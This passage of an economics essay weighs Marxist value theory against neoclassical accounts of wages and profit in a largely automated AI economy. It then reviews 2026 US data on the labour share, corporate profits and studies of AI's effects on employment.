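In the economy with 4,000 units of compute, all 100 people still work eight hours a day, so by Marx's measure they still add 800 hours of value. They receive 1,000 of the 11,000 units of output, which represents about 73 hours. The other 727 hours are surplus value, and the rate of exploitation is 1,000%. With 40,000 units of compute, the rate is 10,000%. Surplus value grows to 792 hours, while owners' income in goods rises from 10,000 units to 100,000.

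Marx's theory doesn't predict that surplus value will vanish in Restrepo's economy, because people there keep working. If all 100 stopped, surplus value would drop from 792 hours to zero. A Marxist could then say that profit had vanished, but owners would still receive 100,000 units a day, because output would fall by exactly the 1,000 units they no longer had to pay in wages.

The two theories contradict each other only if the disappearance of value would affect something owners care about, such as the price of what they sell. Ross (2023) argues that it would in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagines a robot that works ten hours a day, maintains and reproduces itself in four, and makes a widget in the other six. Since the robot costs nothing to produce, competition drives the price of the widget to zero, so the robot's owner has a surplus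 product but no profit.

I don't think competition would drive profits to zero if machines did all the work. Suppose robots can be used to build more robots, and 100 become 125 in a year. Their owner earns 25% a year without selling anything, so she won't use them to make widgets for a lower return. Competition may bring the return on making widgets down to 25%, but not to zero. The return would fall if land, metal or energy became scarce, and income would then go to whoever owned the scarce resource. Either way, owners as a class would still have an income without employing any workers.

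### Whether a machine can create value

The argument that full automation ends profit has four premises:

- The value of a commodity is the labour time socially necessary to produce it.
- Only human labour counts.
- A machine passes on the value it took to make, and no more.
- Total profit equals total surplus value.

If the first two premises only define a unit of measurement, nobody needs to dispute them, and the claim about machines follows from the definition. But the argument then depends entirely on the claim that total profit equals total surplus value, which had problems even before AI. If the first two premises are claims about what causes profit, a Marxist has to explain why human labour is special, and the corn example showed that the arithmetic alone can't do this.

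In *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, Ian Wright (2021) tries to explain the claim in his title. He starts with the strongest objection he can make to it. He imagines a taxi driver hidden in a box, who is then replaced by a robot that drives exactly as he did and costs as much as his wages. Customers notice no difference and the company's profit stays the same, so the robot seems to create as much surplus as the driver did.

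Wright rejects most of the usual Marxist replies. One is that value is a social relation between people, which he says only restates the theory. Another is that workers can go on strike, but he notes that profit also stops when machines break down. A third is that people make machines, to which he responds that they have always made them with the help of other machines.

Wright's own answer is that Marx's theory explains *changes* in profit. He argues that only people cause these changes, by working harder or finding better methods, and he calls this the "causal powers" thesis. Suppose one taxi company uses human drivers, another uses robots, and demand grows for home delivery of restaurant meals. The human drivers notice and start carrying food between passengers, while the robots keep driving as before, so the company with human drivers earns more profit.

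Wright acknowledges that the thesis makes Marx's claim depend on what machines can do. He expects future machines to create surplus value for a time before they become obsolete, and thinks the distinction between human and machine labour will probably disappear eventually. An AI that could do almost all work would also notice the demand for meals. By Wright's reasoning, it would create value, so Song's premise would be false in the economy that Song's model describes.

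Ross objects that Marx never said this. He argues that Einstein was a great source of profit on Wright's account, because the theory of relativity transformed technology, whereas Marx would count only his paid work at the patent office. For Ross, surplus value comes from wage labour, so a slave produces none, however inventive he is. Machines create none because they are commodities, and competition brings the price of what they make down to their cost. But in the third volume of *Capital*, competition equalises profit rates rather than eliminating them, so a machine's owner still earns the average rate. Ross has explained why Marx would say that this profit comes from workers elsewhere, but he hasn't shown that it would stop if there were no workers.

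If wage labour is what matters in Marx's theory, an AI might one day count as a worker. *Inhuman Power* (2019), by Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff, considers capitalism without people. According to Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, the book challenges Marx's humanist assumptions with research on animals and machine learning. Khreiche says it also uses the AI system AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol to question whether creativity is uniquely human. Kjøsen has argued that an AGI could have labour power.

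Marx thought workers sell labour power only if they own it and have nothing else to sell. An AI system that a company rents out doesn't meet the first condition, because the company sells its work, as a slaveholder sells a slave's. AI systems would meet both conditions if the law let them own themselves and they had to earn the money for their electricity and chips. On this view, a change in the law could make computations that had created no value start creating plenty. This is a coherent view of value as a social relation, but it gives no reason to expect owners to run out of profit if the law stays the same, because changing it would not alter how many goods the AI produced.

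### Exploitation and exclusion

Carers in the economy with 4,000 units of compute earn 10 units a day, and Marx's rate of exploitation is 1,000%. By Pigou's definition they are not exploited, because 10 is their marginal product. They are not exploited by Roemer's test either, because if they left with only what they own now, compute alone would produce 10,000 units and owners would be no worse off. In the original economy, owners would have lost more than a third of their income if the workers had left, yet Marx's rate was only a tenth as high.

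Suppose the AI economy also takes over the land, and people without property can't find work that pays enough to live on. They receive no wages and produce no surplus, so Marx's rate of exploitation can't be calculated for them. They aren't exploited by the marginal-productivity definition, because nobody pays them less than they add to output. Cohen's Plain Argument doesn't apply, because they don't make the product. Nor are they exploited by Vrousalis's definition, because owners may have power over them but don't use it to take the fruits of their labour. Almost every definition of exploitation implies that people stop being exploited when they become useless to owners, although they may be much poorer than before.

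Erik Olin Wright's category of non-exploitative oppression fits this situation. Like the settlers in North America whom Wright uses as an example, the owners benefit from keeping others away from land and machines but have no use for their labour.

Some theories of exploitation start from property instead. Burlamaqui (2025), in *Tugan Baranovsky on Marx and on Ethical Socialism*, describes how Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist who worked in the Russian Empire, rejected Marx's theory of surplus value and based his own account of exploitation on property rights. An objection to how property is distributed would still apply after wage labour had ended. Cohen's question of whether owners are morally entitled to the means of production would also still apply, even if "exploitation" were no longer the right word for what is wrong.

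### Who owns the compute

In the example, production is the same whether ten people who do no work own all the compute or all 110 people own equal shares of it.

| Units of compute | Worker's income if ten people own it all | Each owner's income | Worker's income with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 101 |
| 40,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 919 |

The wage is 10 units in every case. As compute grows, almost all of the difference between a poor worker and a rich one comes from how much each owns.

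Ownership is very unequal today. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel report that the US Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and about 42% owned no shares in 2022. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would contribute little to an automated economy. Many AI companies are private, so most people can't invest in them directly.

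Trammell and Patel argue that in the past, capital accumulation limited the inequality it caused, because having more machines per worker lowered the return on each machine and raised wages. Once machines can run without workers, accumulation no longer has these effects, and people who start rich, save more or earn higher returns pull further ahead. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine imported machinery with cheap labour.

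Their remedy is a progressive tax on capital, coordinated internationally. Even a 10% tax on compute income, divided among the 100 workers, would double their income with 4,000 units of compute and multiply it by 11 with 40,000. But the tax would discourage saving, and less saving would slow growth much more than it does now, because growth would come from accumulating capital. Owners could also move their investments quickly. If capital earned 100% a year, an investor with equal amounts in two countries could have twice as much in the low-tax one within a year by reinvesting everything there. Albrecht treats the need for a global tax as a separate claim from the fall in labour's share, and it does need its own argument. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out its income.

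Any of these measures would need political support, and workers would have lost one of their traditional means of getting it, the strike. In the original economy, a strike by all 100 workers would cost the owners income. In the economy with 4,000 units of compute, it would reduce output by 1,000 units but also save the owners 1,000 units in wages, so they would lose no income. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power as well. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive, but don't expect it to by default.

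## What wage, profit and employment data show so far

*Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that American workers received 53.0% of the output of the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947. Both Marx's theory and neoclassical theory can explain a falling labour share, so we need to know how and when it fell to tell them apart.

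### The American labour share

The Bureau adds up the pay and benefits of everyone who works in the sector and divides the total by the value of the sector's output. The sector excludes farms, government, nonprofit institutions and households, and produces about 76% of GDP. People who run their own businesses don't pay themselves a separate wage, so the Bureau assumes they earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector.

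Many news reports used a lower figure, 52.8%, which the Bureau's September release gave for the second quarter. At the end of September, government statisticians revised the national accounts back to 2021 and found that pay had grown faster in the spring than they had thought. The Bureau's index of the labour share, in *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), implies a revised second-quarter figure of about 53.4%, and the share didn't rise afterwards.

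The Commerce Department has a different series, which divides employees' pay and benefits by the income of the whole economy, including government. It counts none of the income of the self-employed as pay. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reported that this share was 49.6% in the third quarter, and that 2026 was on track to be the first year on record below one half. But 1929, the first year in the series, was also below one half, at 49.5%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025). (Far more Americans were self-employed then, many of them on farms, so the two years aren't really comparable.)

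The table's 63.9% figure for early 2000, which the September revision did not cover, comes from Popular Information's *a new low for american workers*. The Commerce figures for 2021 and 2025 come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' 2026 update.

| Series | Period | Labour share | (1 − share) ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonfarm business | Q1 2000 | 63.9% | 56% |
| | 2017 | 56.5% | 77% |
| | Q2 2026, as first published | 52.8% | 89% |
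| | Q2 2026, revised | 53.4% | 87% |
| | Q3 2026 | 53.0% | 89% |
| Whole economy | 1929 | 49.5% | 102% |
| | 2021 | 53.0% | 89% |
| | 2025 | 50.9% | 96% |
| | Q3 2026 | 49.6% | 102% |

### A rough rate of exploitation

If we treat the last column of the table as a rate of exploitation, that rate rose from 56% in early 2000 to 89% in 2026 in nonfarm business. In an eight-hour day, the time a worker takes to produce the value of her wage fell from about 5.1 hours to 4.2.

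Suppose that 53 of every 100 dollars of output go to workers, and that 15 of the other 47 replace worn-out equipment. Marx would count those 15 as constant capital, so the surplus is 32 and the rate of exploitation is 32/53, or 60%, rather than the 89% obtained by counting all 47 as surplus. If 5 of the 53 dollars are senior managers' pay, and a Marxist counts that pay as part of the surplus, the rate rises to 77%. Marx also held that people who only buy, sell or lend add no value, and that their wages come out of the surplus other workers produce. If another 12 of the 53 dollars go to them, the rate rises to 136%.

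These amounts are invented, but they show that two Marxists could get very different rates from the same accounts. Self-employment also complicates the calculation, because the Bureau divides self-employed people's income into pay and profit. A plumber who works alone has no employer, so she earns neither a wage nor surplus value in Marx's sense.

Nonfinancial corporations have no self-employed workers, and the Bureau separates their profits from depreciation, taxes and interest. Each figure in the table equals 100 in 2017.

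| Nonfinancial corporations | 2024 | 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 115.5 | 118.0 | 121.8 |
| Real hourly pay | 108.8 | 110.2 | 110.6 |
| Labour cost per unit of output | 120.9 | 123.1 | 123.7 |
| Depreciation, taxes, interest and similar costs per unit | 114.7 | 122.4 | 124.3 |
| Price per unit | 125.6 | 128.9 | 132.9 |
| Profit per unit, before tax | 170.6 | 169.2 | 193.7 |

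Profit per dollar of pay was 57% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than in 2017. The cruder rate for nonfarm business rose by only about 14% over the same period, because it also includes costs that grew more slowly than profit. So heavier depreciation doesn't explain why these companies' workers got a smaller share.

Real hourly pay rose by 10.6% while output per hour rose by 21.8%. Marx's theory and the task model both allow real pay to rise while labour's share falls. But the figures are inconsistent with the simplest version of Marx's theory, in which the real wage stays the same.

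### Prices and pay in 2026

The economist Jared Bernstein, who blogs as econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, gives a simple formula for changes in the share:

change in labour share = growth of pay − inflation − growth of productivity

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay in nonfarm business grew by 4.5% and productivity by 2.1%. The labour share fell by about 1.6%, from 53.9% to 53.0%, which means the prices businesses charged rose by about 4%. Consumer prices rose by about 3.5%, so workers' real pay rose by 1%. Roughly two thirds of the fall in the labour share came from real pay growing more slowly than productivity, and the rest from businesses' prices rising faster than consumer prices.

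Prices mattered even more in the spring. In the second quarter, nonfinancial corporations' prices rose at an annual rate of 5.9%, while their labour cost per unit fell slightly and their profit per unit rose at an annual rate of 39%. Their productivity was growing no faster than in late 2025. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) describes oil-driven inflation in the spring and summer, which explains such a sudden jump in profit better than machines replacing workers does.

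A neoclassical economist would expect competing employers to raise pay again once prices settle. Marx would expect workers to have to fight for raises, since he thought most wage demands only defended what workers already had. One year of data isn't enough to tell which prediction is right. If workers' marginal product has risen several years from now but pay still hasn't caught up, that will be evidence against the competitive theory.

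### Why the share fell

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, discussed the longer decline in labor's share of national income in a November 2026 address, *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality*. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), he said that the share began to fall in 2001, fell faster after the pandemic, and dropped particularly steeply over the past year. He listed three explanations from economists' research: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries with fewer and larger firms, and workers' weaker bargaining power.

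Some of the decline in labour's share comes from business owners taking their pay as profit instead of salary. American tax changes made it profitable for owners to run their businesses as partnerships or "S corporations", whose profits are taxed as the owners' personal income. Suppose a surgeon used to draw a $400,000 salary from her clinic and now takes $150,000 as salary and $250,000 as profit. She does the same work for the same money, but $250,000 now counts towards capital's share instead of labour's. The economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, whose work Bernstein describes, attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share since 2000 to such changes, mostly in professional services, finance and health care.

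If the same were true of nonfarm business, labor's share would now be about 57% instead of 53%, and the rough rate of exploitation would be about 77%. Most of the rise in that rate since 2000 would remain. Barr also says that labor's share still trends downward after adjustments of this kind.

*The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, divides the economy into 14 sectors. It asks whether the labor share fell because output moved towards sectors that pay out less in wages, or because wages shrank relative to output within each sector. The whole decline from 2019 to 2024 took place within sectors, as it did in the two earlier episodes examined, 1999–2004 and 2007–2012.

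This is evidence against the explanation that globalisation lowered the labour share by shifting America from manufacturing to other industries. It doesn't rule out the explanation that manufacturers moved their most labour-intensive work abroad. It also can't separate the effects of automation from those of market power. If a large retailer with few workers relative to its sales takes customers from small shops with more, the labour share falls within retail even if no shop has changed how it works.

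The New York economists also found that the share moved after the pandemic much as it had in earlier cycles. Before 2000, it usually rose in a recession, fell in the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. They saw little reason to expect anything different this time. But they wrote in June, before the second- and third-quarter figures came out, and the late rise hasn't appeared yet.

Low unemployment makes the fall in labor's share harder to explain, because in both Marx's theory and the usual models of bargaining, employers have to offer more when few people are looking for work. Bernstein points out that the share has been falling while unemployment is low. International Business Times reported in December 2026 that weekly claims for unemployment benefits were at their lowest in decades.

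Workers may now have less power than low unemployment suggests. Roytburg describes hiring as weak, so employed workers may find it hard to get another job. Total hours worked in nonfarm business rose by only 0.2% in the year to the third quarter, while output rose by 2.3%. A search model would predict weak pay growth in such a market because workers' outside options are poor. Marx's reserve army explains weak pay growth less well because unemployment is low.

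GDN Online lists the decline of unions among the causes of the falling labour share. In Marx's account, weaker unions should mean lower wages. In the simplest neoclassical model, which assumes perfect competition, a union can only push the wage above the market level, which eliminates some jobs, and its decline should have brought those jobs back. Under monopsony, a union can offset the employer's power over wages, and its decline can lower pay without adding jobs. Evidence that weaker unions reduced the labour share would therefore count against the perfectly competitive model, but not against the monopsony model that many neoclassical economists now use.

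In *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, Phillips (2026) quotes Michael Feroli of JPMorgan, who found that nonfinancial corporations' rate of return was still high by historical standards in early 2026 and had shifted upwards after the pandemic. If companies had only installed more machines per worker, with the same technology and perfect competition, the return on each machine should have fallen, so something else must have kept it up. Automation could have done so by giving machines more tasks, but so could higher markups or cheaper labour.

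A high return also counts against seeing the last few years as an example of Marx's falling rate of profit. It doesn't refute the estimates of a long decline in the world rate, which cover many more countries and a much longer period, and Marx's theory allows the rate of profit to rise for a time.

### Other countries

The American labour share has fallen, but in the data Autor and Kausik used for Japan and ten European countries, the share rose slightly between 1995 and about 2020. Those countries can buy the same computers and robots, which suggests that new technology alone did not cause the American decline. Differences in laws, unions and competition are an obvious explanation, though countries also differ in how quickly firms adopt new machines.

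In its September update to *World Employment and Social Outlook*, the International Labour Organization (2024) estimated that labour's share of income worldwide fell slightly, by 1.6 percentage points, between 2004 and 2024, with about 40% of the fall in the pandemic years of 2020 to 2022. Its figures are not comparable with the American ones because it makes its own estimate of what the self-employed earn from their labour, which matters a great deal in poor countries where most people work for themselves.

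### How much is due to AI

Most of the decline in the American labour share came too early for generative AI to have caused it. The share in nonfarm business fell by 10.9 percentage points between early 2000 and the third quarter of 2026, and 7.4 points of that fall had happened by 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the falling share came mostly from a decade of ordinary automation, restrained hiring and capital spending. He thought AI had so far added only more concentration among large firms.

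Overall productivity figures support him. Output per hour in nonfarm business has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947. AI could still have reduced pay or employment in particular jobs without changing these figures much.

The best-known evidence that AI has reduced employment concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) used records up to July 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It compared occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI can do. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, after controlling for anything that affected all of a firm's workers alike. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held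 steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to replace work rather than assist it.

The comparison within firms is the study's main strength, because a company that cuts back when interest rates rise usually cuts many kinds of job. The comparison can't rule out every other cause. For example, technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and a firm that later regretted this might have stopped hiring junior programmers in particular. The results were similar without technology firms, which makes that explanation less likely.

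Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. They used résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing. Junior employment fell mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors, not because they dismissed them. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

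Studies of the wider labour market found much smaller effects. The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Martha Gimbel and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly the mix of American occupations had changed since ChatGPT appeared. It had changed only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and some of the change began before ChatGPT's release. This is compatible with the payroll study. If young people in the most exposed occupations were 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their employment would remove about a quarter of 1% of all jobs, which would be hard to detect in national data.

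In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard had better data on who used AI. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including journalists, teachers and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time, but only 3–7% of that gain showed up as higher earnings, which amounts to a pay rise of at most about 0.2%.

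A Marxist could call the rest relative surplus value, arguing that workers produced more in the same day for nearly the same pay. But workers may have used the time saved for longer breaks or more careful work instead of more output. A neoclassical economist could answer that pay takes time to adjust, as Clark and Hicks said. The survey data are from 2023 and 2024, which is too early to distinguish a delay from a lasting gap between pay and marginal product.

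AI can raise output much more in a job that suits it. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant at different times for different groups. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. Inexperienced agents improved the most, while the most experienced worked only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

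Higher productivity could explain why firms hire fewer beginners even though AI helps them most. If each agent solves 15% more customer problems and the number of problems stays the same, a firm needs about one-eighth fewer agents. The easiest way to reduce their number is not to replace those who leave. Both Marx and a neoclassical economist would also expect pay to fall in a job that beginners can learn faster, because it requires less training.

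In the American payroll data, young workers in exposed occupations lost employment but not much pay. This is a problem for the simplest competitive model, in which wages fall until everyone who wants a job at the going rate has one. Efficiency-wage models allow for job losses without large pay cuts. In Marx's account, unemployed young workers would eventually weaken the bargaining position of those who still have jobs. If experienced workers' pay fell while the amount they add to output did not, that would be evidence for his mechanism.

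All these studies use data that end in mid-2025 or earlier, when AI systems were much less capable than they are at the end of 2026. They found little effect, which is good evidence about chatbots but weak evidence about agents that can carry out long tasks. Phillips notes that some researchers already think AI is squeezing workers' pay.

### Profits and the AI boom

American corporate earnings reached $4.42 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, or 13.4% of GDP (EconoTimes, *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP*, 2026). Earnings grew 23% over the previous year, while GDP in current dollars grew 6%. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, puts after-tax profits at 12.2% of GDP, up from 5.8% in 2000. Part of that increase came from lower corporate taxes, so not all of it was at the expense of wages.

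Baker also reports that between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose by 303% in computers and electronics and by 270% in the information industry, while GDP rose by 54%. Both industries sell AI or the equipment for it. But profits also rose by 292% in chemicals, which includes drugs, and by 590% in fossil fuels. AI can therefore be only part of the explanation, and Baker puts more weight on concentration, weaker unions, and longer and stronger patents and copyrights.

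The profits of companies that supply AI equipment are poor evidence that AI is profitable. Suppose a data-centre company buys chips for $10 billion and writes them off over five years. The chipmaker spent $4 billion making them, so it records a profit of $6 billion this year, while the buyer records a cost of only $2 billion. Their combined profit this year is $4 billion higher, even if the chips have not yet been used. The buyer records the other $8 billion of costs over the next four years, so if the AI brings in no revenue, the two companies together end up $4 billion worse off.

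Kalecki's result implies that for a whole economy, too, an investment boom raises profits now whether or not the investment turns out to be worthwhile. Some of the extra profit is earned abroad, because America imports much of the equipment. Roytburg reports that net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion by August 2026, compared with about $50 billion a year up to 2023.

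The return on AI investment is what data-centre owners earn from it after paying for electricity and replacing obsolete chips. This is hard to measure because the largest technology companies combine this income with their other income in their accounts. A high return wouldn't favour either theory, because a neoclassical economist could attribute it to compute being productive or scarce, and a Marxist to surplus value produced by workers elsewhere.

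Profits go mainly to wealthy households. In his November speech, Barr cited the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey of household finances, in which the wealthiest tenth held nearly three quarters of the country's wealth and the bottom half held about 2%. Households between these two groups held only 17% of publicly traded shares. If another percentage point of national income moved from wages to profits, most American families would therefore get back very little of what they lost in wages.
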